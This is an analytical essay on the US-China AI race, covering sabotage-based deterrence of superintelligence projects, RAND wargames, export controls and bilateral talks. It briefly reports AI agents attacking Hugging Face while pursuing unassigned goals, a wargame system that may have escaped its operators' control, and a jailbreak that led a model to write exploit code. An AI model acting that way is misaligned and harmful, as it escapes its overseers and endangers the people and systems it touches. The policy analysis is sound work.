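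Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states threaten to disable a rival's superintelligence project, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. They would have reason to do so because a state that built superintelligence and controlled it could dominate them, and one that lost control of it could destroy everyone. Their options escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this position, even if they don't realise it.

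Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival builds superintelligence alone, and will therefore stop the rival by force. But even a very fearful state may lack the information, the means or the nerve to attack.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project costs 20 and is worth 50 if it succeeds. A government that thinks rivals will stop the project with probability s expects a net gain of 50(1 − s) − 20, so it gives up the project only if s is above 0.6. To stop the project, rivals have to detect it, decide to act and then succeed. If each step has an 80% chance, all three happen only 51% of the time, and the government goes ahead. Each step needs a chance of more than about 84% for the threat of sabotage or attack to deter the government.

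#### Can rivals see the project?

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be reliable enough to act on. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the pictures don't show what the engineers are training or whether they have found a more efficient method. A government might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

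Hendrycks and colleagues expect ordinary espionage to provide the missing information, and commercial laboratories are easier to spy on than missile bases. But relying on espionage would give each state a reason to want the other's laboratories to stay insecure, and laboratories that spies can enter are also easier for criminals to rob. Better security would protect model weights but leave rivals less sure of what the laboratories are doing.

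#### When should they act?

Mazarr objects that progress toward superintelligence has no threshold as clear as a missile launch, which sensors can detect within minutes. The most natural candidate in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. But a laboratory might reach that point over two years, handing over a little more of its research each month. Its rivals would have to choose when to attack, and in every month they could reasonably decide to wait for better evidence.

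A vague threshold can still deter if a cautious government stays well short of it. But it can also lead to a war that neither side wanted if one government unknowingly crosses it. In her volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that most of the danger comes from the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives, when states are most likely to miscalculate. She proposes shortening that period by developing AI faster, but this would leave the trailing state even less time to find out what it was facing.

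#### What if the computers are spread out?

Sabotage stops a project only if the developer cannot move it elsewhere. A company can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and divide the training among many sites, so losing one data centre may set the work back by months without destroying the model. A government that fears an attack could also put its computers underground.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that fortified data centres would take years longer to build and cost far more, and that cyberattacks could still reach them. The long construction would also give rivals time to respond. This is a good answer for a project that needs the largest possible data centres, but if researchers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, there will be more places to hide the training.

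Iraq's nuclear programme shows how an attack can make a project much harder to detect without ending it. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq then moved its effort into a secret uranium enrichment programme and assigned many more people to it. Inspectors discovered the extent of that programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

#### Would sabotage lead to war?

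Rendall and colleagues doubt that either of the two countries at the frontier of AI would start a preventive war, partly because both have nuclear weapons. Mazarr also doubts that a threat to start one would be credible. This is a serious problem for deterrence, because the racing state may not believe that its rival would attack a data centre if the strike might end in a nuclear exchange.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states limit the danger by agreeing in advance which responses are part of the standoff, and by building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They expect covert interference and cyberattacks to make missiles unnecessary. Sabotage has stayed limited before. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran did not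 go to war over it, but it replaced the centrifuges and kept enriching uranium.

Cyberattacks are cheap to use, but they make poor threats. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, point out that a state can test a missile in public, but revealing a cyberweapon prompts the target to repair the flaw it exploits. The target also cannot tell whether a hidden intrusion is meant for spying or for an imminent attack. A government practising MAIM would therefore have to hide its best cyberweapons from the rivals it wanted to deter. Booth and Reddie created a wargame called Tantalus to compare how well threats work across cyber, conventional and nuclear operations, because records of real crises rarely show when a threat prevented an attack.

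The threat of sabotage may speed up the race. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the logic of nuclear deterrence fails when the winner keeps its monopoly almost indefinitely, because each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other does. A government that expected sabotage next month might switch its system on this month, which would be especially dangerous if its makers could not yet control it.

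Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is more likely to make governments cautious than to create a stable arrangement. A government planning a very large, visible project has good reason to worry about sabotage. The threat is less effective against small or hidden projects, and it may not deter a government that believes it is only weeks from winning.

### Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise and Breakwater

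RAND has used exercises to study how American officials might respond to a rival's lead. Smith and colleagues ran one of these, Two Moonshots, six times. In its scenario, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says its system has passed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

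The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to assess frontier AI at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies that build it. Many recommended investment and looser energy regulations to speed up American progress. They also looked for ways to give the laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

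The players disagreed about how far to go against China. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive steps, some of which the government could take only by bypassing its normal procedures. Those who cared more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. They all had the same facts about the scenario, so their recommendations depended largely on what they believed AGI would do.

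*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, describes six sessions held in 2025 with RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials. In the Cyber Surprise scenario, China has the advantage from the start. US intelligence discovers LING MAO, a Chinese AI system that finds and repairs software flaws. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks because the flaws they were using are disappearing.

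Although repairing one's own software is almost purely defensive, the players saw that it would soon end an American advantage. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access while it lasted, and some suggested intelligence operations to obtain the model itself. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". This is the commitment problem playing out over days, because the United States could act against the system now but perhaps not next week, and no Chinese promise could replace the lost access.

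Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecommunications, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points toward Beijing but doesn't settle who is responsible, since the system may have escaped its operators' control or a third party may be exploiting the confusion. Players also knew too little about LING MAO and how close American models were to matching it. They asked for advance plans to protect infrastructure, manage the economic damage and coordinate with allies.

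Like the Robot Insurgency runs, these exercises had only American roles, so they show what Americans may propose when they think they are running out of time to act, but not how China would retaliate. A later report by Smith and colleagues covers 26 games, including some with the Cyber Surprise scenario. It relies on players' feedback, so it shows which measures they thought necessary but cannot show that those measures would work.

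RAND has since designed Breakwater, a game about preventive action, which it introduces in *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). The game centers on the possibility that one competitor might attack the other's AI industry with military force, cyberattacks or other means, either to secure its own lead or to keep the rival from reaching AGI first. RAND uses it to study when competitors would attack and how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they accept. By April 2026, RAND had drawn only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, which are not enough to determine which pressures matter most.

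Beliefs also matter in another RAND paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper finds that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because a leader who comes to take rogue AI seriously may also see more reason to attack a rival that is ahead.

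Formal models can separate the pressures that a game mixes together. Root starts with the United States and China in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation would bring the highest economic growth but both choose sabotage. Root then adds weapons that an AI breakthrough might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the competition less stable. Repeated rounds often help players cooperate because they can punish cheating later, but this works badly if one player might soon be too strong to punish.

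Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is in practice. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a 2025 study by Zachary Burdette and others at the low end. No state has yet faced a rival that was clearly about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, so neither view has been directly tested.

### Five governments, one mistake

One government can order a strike on its own. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem this creates in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, which affects all twenty countries.

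The same could happen with sabotage. Suppose five states could attack a harmless foreign AI project, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging an attack necessary. The chance that none attacks is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one does is about 41%. With two such states, it would be 19%. If the same five states faced three separate false alarms, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would rise to about 79%.

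Mistaken sabotage can happen even if no government is reckless and each judges the danger correctly nine times out of ten. The government that acts is the one that overestimates the danger most. As more states acquire the means to sabotage AI projects, it becomes more likely that one of them will use those means because it has misjudged the danger.

Real governments don't judge independently, because allies share intelligence and may all believe the same false report. If the five states always made the same mistakes, the chance of an attack would be 10%, not 41%. Before the 2003 invasion, several intelligence services wrongly believed that Iraq still had chemical or biological weapons. Some of their governments, including those of France and Germany, opposed the war anyway but could not stop the United States and Britain from starting it.

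Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that someone in this position should give weight to the judgement of others who could have acted and did not. If the five states attacked only when at least three agreed, the chance of a mistaken attack would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. But they would also be more likely to leave a dangerous project alone. If each state had an independent 60% chance of recognising the danger, at least one would do so 99% of the time, while three or more would do so only 68% of the time.

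A government planning secret sabotage can consider why other capable states with similar information have held back, even though it can hardly ask its rivals to vote on the plan. Those states may have seen something it missed, or they may be hoping that someone else will take the risk.

### Can the leading state reassure the others?

In the earlier example, A would have no reason to attack if falling behind weakened it less. If better defences kept its later chance of winning at 0.3 instead of 0.1, A could get up to 0.4 a period after B's breakthrough. That is as much as it could expect from war, and peace would also give it the larger share now. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend this kind of resilience for the United States, including ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Their aim is to avoid disaster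 while AGI is being developed, whoever develops it first.

The leading state can also try to convince the others that it will not abuse its lead. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. The United States would keep developing AI but commit not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it became able to. They argue that this would not be a concession, because the United States has its own interest in avoiding a preventive war, which would do it great harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

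Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival sees a 50% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The chance of all three, the worst case, is 24%. If the rival counts that outcome as a loss of 100 points and an attack that reliably prevents it as a loss of 20, its expected loss from waiting is 24, so it attacks. If American measures reduce the last probability from 80% to 60%, the expected loss from waiting falls to 18 and the rival waits.

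The rival may also expect to catch up in a few years, in which case American promises need to hold only until then. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claim in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, but a state that is uncertain may need far less than complete trust.

A state can send a costly signal, an action that would not be worth taking if the state did not mean it. Patell and Guest distinguish four types by when the state bears the cost and whether the cost depends on keeping the promise.

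| Signal | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The state pays later if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that leaders would be ashamed to break |
| Sunk costs | The state pays now, whatever it does later | Scrapping an expensive weapons project |
| Installment costs | The state keeps paying over time, whatever it does later | Funding a permanent team of foreign inspectors |
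| Reducible costs | The state pays now and recovers some of the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving a deposit with a third party |

They also describe foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling very difficult or impossible instead of only discouraging it. Their more practical proposals include diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how a model should behave, and changing who inside the government may use the most powerful systems and for what. Other proposals, such as systems that degrade automatically, depend on technology that does not exist yet.

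Most signals of peaceful intent have to stay credible after the state that sends them becomes far more powerful, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose an aggressive American leader values domination at 100 points and would lose 10 points of reputation by breaking a public promise not to seek it. That leader would make the promise and break it once the AI system was ready. A peaceful leader would make the same promise, so a rival would learn nothing from it. The rival could tell the two leaders apart only if the penalty for breaking the promise were above 100 points, and few domestic political systems would accept one that large.

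It is also unclear who would punish a broken promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation.

The same difficulty weakens agreements in which both sides hold back. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a formal model in which two states repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret until AGI arrives. Inspections deter less cheating as AGI seems to get closer, because little time remains to punish a cheater. For example, if cheating gained a state 6 points and each remaining month of punishment took away 1, the threat of punishment would deter cheating with a year to go but not with four months to go.

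Intentions can also change without any change in power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. A rival may trust the present American government but fear the next one, or expect that near-total power would corrupt any government. In 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons left on its territory. In 2014, under a different president, Russia annexed Crimea.

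Limits on weapons are harder to abandon than statements of intent, but states can still abandon them. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their defences against ballistic missiles so that neither could expect to attack without retaliation. The treaty allowed either side to leave with six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002. If AI were shifting power much faster, a rival might not consider six months' warning enough.

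## How do beliefs about the race make restraint look like defeat?

A government can slow down its own AI developers without signing a treaty, but it will hesitate if it expects a rival to use the time to overtake it. How long it can slow them down without losing its lead seems to depend on how far ahead it is.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, argues that developers should improve their models more slowly. He says that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued goals nobody had given them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

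Developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators working inside the companies would check that they had. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators whatever its competitors did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states.

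If limits among democracies slow them down by more than their lead over China, Amodei writes, Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. He therefore wants to make that lead as large as possible.

In an invented example, American models score 100 on some scale of ability, Chinese models score 90, and both gain 20 points a year, so China is six months behind. If the United States alone halves its pace, the gap shrinks by 10 points a year and disappears after 12 months. By then the United States has given up six months of progress, which was its whole lead. If it stops completely, the lead is gone in six months.

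### How large a lead is enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, replied to Amodei in the newsletter ChinaTalk. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should first get further ahead through tighter export controls, and could then slow down more comfortably. She asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the answer depends more on how threatening China seems than on how good its models are.

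Suppose the American leaders in the example have a six-month lead and insist on staying three months ahead. They can then give up three months of their lead by slowing down. If alarming news about Chinese power stations makes them insist on six months, they can't slow down at all, even though neither country's models have changed. If chip controls then add three months to the lead but the leaders now want nine, they still can't slow down.

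American policy had already moved in this direction. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies. For advanced chips, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible", as quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*. No lead can satisfy that goal, because a larger one is always possible.

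In September 2026, President Trump wrote that the United States was "leading China, and all others", but he still opposed slowing down. According to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing safety rules into law would lose the race, and Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. These leaders wanted to protect the American lead, whereas Amodei hoped to give up some of it for safety.

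Qian examines several reasons people give for expecting China to catch up:

- China has many engineers, and some prominent researchers have returned from the United States. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Industry uses almost two thirds of it, however, and Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, which extra power cannot replace.
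- China is supposed to have more data. But laboratories in both countries train their models largely on the same internet, where only about 1.1% of the content is in Chinese.

She also finds that people confuse having the best models with other kinds of success, such as selling AI products or spreading them through the economy. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, puts a similar objection to Amodei. He asks which capabilities the United States has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would give it military domination.

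Some margin is still reasonable, because public tests cover only the models that developers release, and a government's rival may have a better one in secret. But leaders who want a margin could decide its size in advance and say what evidence would change it. Without a set size, any Chinese success can become a reason to delay safety measures.

### Which gap?

Claims about the gap often disagree because they measure different things.

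| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, combining scores from many tests (Epoch Capabilities Index) | Chinese models are months behind | Qian |
| Which of two anonymous answers people prefer (Chatbot Arena) | The US advantage fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months | *Mutually Assured Deregulation* |
| Computing power for AI | The US has about nine times as much | Parrack |
| Electricity generation | China has about twice as much | Qian |

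The 13 months in the second row ended in February 2025, so that figure is weak evidence about the end of 2026. It also measures which answers people like, and two models may write equally pleasant answers to everyday questions even if one is much better at finding software flaws.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in October, Parrack (2026) puts the American lead at only a few months in research and development but several years in computing power. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, so a few months would not be enough for him. On his own argument, most of that time would have to come from a wider lead or an agreement with China.

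Even a correct measurement of a country's AI lead can be misleading if the lead is easy to steal. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched the leading American models. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining American chips illegally and of using others remotely through Thailand. The US government has also accused half a dozen Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model to copy another model's answers. China's government rejects these accusations, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight by copying or theft.

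People with a stake in the outcome may choose whichever description suits them. As head of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, Jensen Huang said that China was only "nanoseconds behind", according to Gulf News' *Who controls AI rules?*. No test in the table shows a gap anywhere near that small. He was arguing against export restrictions on his company's products, and a close race makes such restrictions look useless. The same description can persuade a politician that the country has no time for safety rules.

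### How a slowdown looks from Beijing

In the earlier example, China is 10 points behind and needs six months to reach the present American level. If both countries agreed to halve their pace, the gap would still be 10 points, but China would need a year to close it, even if Americans had proposed the slowdown purely for safety. If only the United States slowed down, China would catch up. Each government therefore has some reason to see the kind of slowdown the other prefers as a defeat.

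China's government has rejected calls to slow development. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told CBS News that the government sees the idea as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". Amodei's essay gave some grounds for this suspicion, since he openly wants democracies to stay as far ahead as possible. Two days after the essay appeared, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the governance of AI. The state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", in a passage that Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

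Chinese leaders acknowledge the danger. President Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026 and a month later called for countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in a paper he shared with CBS News that the hidden danger of human extinction was "growing by the day". In Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chinese experts argue that even the winner of a race could not escape the risks of AI, and that cooperation is the only way forward. Their argument, which appeared in Global Times, suits a government that wants to share the risks without limiting its own developers, but it may still be true.

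Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that China and the United States should build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing. The two countries could manage risks together, for example through warnings and shared safety research, while both keep developing AI as fast as they can.

American officials cite China's refusal as a reason for their own. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that nobody could check whether it was keeping a promise, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The lack of inspections is a much greater obstacle to a treaty on development than to exchanging warnings, because a government that receives a description of a software flaw can test it for itself.

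### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered that no foreign person could use Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models without an export licence. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, its most capable public model. It offered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, only to selected organisations.

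This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreigners, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models already in public use could find the same flaws.

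| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce issues the order and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring Fable 5 worldwide |

By the end of June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. In a 30 June letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports.

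Anthropic already restricted access from China, so the order mainly affected users in other countries, and it made no exception for allies. India is the company's second-largest market, and some Indian government agencies had recently gained access to a Mythos model through a cybersecurity programme, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Critics said the order had given Chinese developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

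The security case for the order is that a government can't take back a dangerous capability once a foreign attacker has used it. Loveless (2026) explains in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that if officials believed the jailbreak could unlock such a capability, they had reason to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. But nationality was a poor basis for the restriction. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that users can disguise where they are, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. A suspension of a day or two while experts examined the flaw would be easy to defend. But the order lasted 18 days and began without a written explanation, and it showed other countries that they could lose an American defensive tool overnight.

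### The November chip rule

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on this practice. The bureau wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using "data centers in third countries", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

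A supplier now needs a licence to deliver advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in a restricted country, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The limit equals the full power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of such chips, so the limit leaves room for small customers but not for a frontier laboratory.

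Beyond China, the rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department sees a higher risk that someone there will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if they file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Brazilian company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in Brazil can import without one.

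Data centres in other countries, including American allies, have to find out who owns their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that later starts serving a restricted company above the limit needs a licence even for chips it has already installed. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one. The new requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

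The bureau announced that it had written the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that American officials were split over the rule. The firm also questions the rule's legal basis, because the bureau had earlier advised that export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power.

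China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. China could retaliate by restricting minerals that American chipmakers need. Yet three days after the rule appeared, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, Global Times (2026) reported. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing saw its relationship with Trump as the best way to stop further controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

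### Do export controls make warnings less likely?

The security case for chip controls does not depend on trust. The United States does not need to inspect Chinese laboratories to refuse to sell them chips, so controls offer some protection while neither side can check the other's compliance with a treaty. Qian and Parrack both see chips as a serious constraint on Chinese developers. If controls keep China further behind, they give the United States more time to make its own systems safe, but they give China no reason to make its systems safe.

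Controls may also make China less willing to report an incident. In the earlier reporting example, a government lost 25 by disclosing an incident, and it reported if the chance of being caught was above 37.5%. Suppose a candid report would also lead its rival to impose new chip controls, causing it to lose another 10. The government now loses 35 by disclosing, and it reports only if the chance of being caught is above 62.5%.

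Only controls that depend on the report have this effect. If the United States were going to impose the same controls anyway, China would lose the same chips whether or not it reported an incident. The November rule depends on where a company is headquartered and how much computing power it rents, neither of which changes when China admits an accident. But the bureau can also require a licence when it decides that particular chips present an unacceptable risk, and it can add more destinations. An official in Beijing can't rule out that a report would influence those decisions. A promise not to use incident reports as grounds for new controls would reduce the problem, if China believed it.

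Controls can also do damage by making all contact with the other country look suspicious. Huang complained in April 2026 that American and Chinese researchers were not in contact because Americans saw China as an adversary. He had a commercial interest in selling chips, but a warning is easier to check and act on if the engineers on both sides already know each other.

Xi's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that new controls need not end talks about safety. They are weak evidence about what China would do in an emergency, because a leader can call for coordination without giving up much.

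### Does removing safety rules help to win?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the race is a bad reason to remove safety rules even if national security is the only goal. He calls the belief that the race justifies removing them the "Regulation Sacrifice". For example, supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2025 warned that the United States would lose the race to China without it. The ban did not become law.

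The belief depends on three claims: that going faster produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down, and that being ahead makes a country safer. Abiri disputes all three. He cites the fall from 9% to 2% as evidence that leads soon disappear. If a country permanently gives up a safeguard to gain a few months, its rival will soon have the same capability and the safeguard will still be gone. If the rival removes its own safeguards in response, both countries are worse off.

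The 2% figure is too old to prove that leads always vanish, and Chinese models remain months behind on Epoch's index. But a lead of a few months is short compared with how long a law lasts, so Abiri's objection to permanent sacrifices still holds.

His argument that rules need not slow companies down is less certain. He points out that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry and helped create Tesla and its Chinese rival BYD. But a rule that requires three months of testing before release may delay a developer by three months. He argues more convincingly that unclear rules also cause delays. The June order took Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks without a published standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

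The third claim is the weakest when applied to dangers that a lead in AI cannot stop. Abiri expects AI to help small groups with few resources make biological weapons. A country can have the best models and still suffer an attack by a group using an older one. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA would protect both the leading country and its rival. In the longer run, he fears that competing states will use systems they cannot control because each wants to be first. Better offensive weapons would not protect either state from its own uncontrolled system.

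Parrack also favours caution, but from a nearly opposite view of America's position. A country with a large and lasting advantage in computing power can use some of it for safety and still keep up. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. Research speed rises less than computing power because researchers can't do all their work in parallel.

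These two figures fit a rule in which speed grows with the square root of computing power, since √3.5 is about 1.87. Suppose the Chinese laboratory has 1 unit of computing power and uses all of it for research. If the American laboratory uses 2 of its 3.5 units for research, it still works about 1.4 times as fast and has 1.5 units, or about 43% of its total, left for safety and security.

Slowing down may also delay a developer less than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back weeks to months in 2026. A developer that avoids such setbacks by working more carefully could finish almost as soon as one that rushes.

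Abiri thinks a lead won't last long enough to justify sacrificing safety rules, while Parrack thinks the American advantage is large enough to make that sacrifice unnecessary. The case for removing the rules therefore requires a lead that lasts long enough to be worth winning but is so narrow that a few months of caution would lose it. The lead also has to add more security than removing the rules takes away.

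A government could believe it is in that position, especially if it expects AI to start improving itself very quickly. A lead of a few months might then become a lasting advantage. But a developer in such a race would also have the least time to correct a mistake, and it could still lose its lead to theft.

Parrack's estimates are preliminary and depend on several conditions. China might pool its computing power in one project while American companies keep theirs apart. In a hypothetical case where four American companies split nine units equally and China has one, each company has 2.25 units, which is still more than China but a smaller lead than the national figure suggests. Spies might also steal the best American models, so Parrack wants to use some of the extra time to protect the laboratories.

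A leader's caution also doesn't make its rival careful. If a rival racing to catch up loses control of its system, the leader suffers too. The leader could reduce that danger by sharing safety methods, but it will be reluctant if it thinks its own safety depends on keeping the rival as far behind as possible.

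## What have the United States and China agreed, and what did rivalry keep out?

Neither government wants to strengthen its rival, so their agreements on AI have been narrow. None of them limits what either country may build. In November 2024, the two governments affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, they agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel. Two months later, an American official said their leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

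### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

President Biden and President Xi held their countries' first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, and the two sides authorised further talks.

American officials went to those talks in Geneva in May 2024 hoping to discuss AI that escapes its makers' control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated this danger as academic and soon turned to American export controls on chips. The Americans regarded those controls as a matter of national security and would not bargain over them, so the two delegations had little left to discuss. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

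Two American officials of the time explain the failure differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials suspect a "trap" whenever Washington proposes limits on a capability. He also thinks they were less interested in artificial general intelligence than Americans were, so a loss of control seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested or unaware. He thinks their technologists follow American work closely and that China is behind because it lacks computing power.

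A frightening demonstration could change Chinese policy if Sullivan is right, but Remler thinks Chinese officials already understood the danger and had other reasons to talk about chips. Remler also wants American negotiators to be wary. Many in Washington now believe that earlier agreements, such as the one that brought China into the World Trade Organization, disadvantaged American companies.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their wording still allows a state to have AI interpret radar data or recommend targets, as long as a person decides whether to fire. The Los Angeles Times summarises their statement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise.

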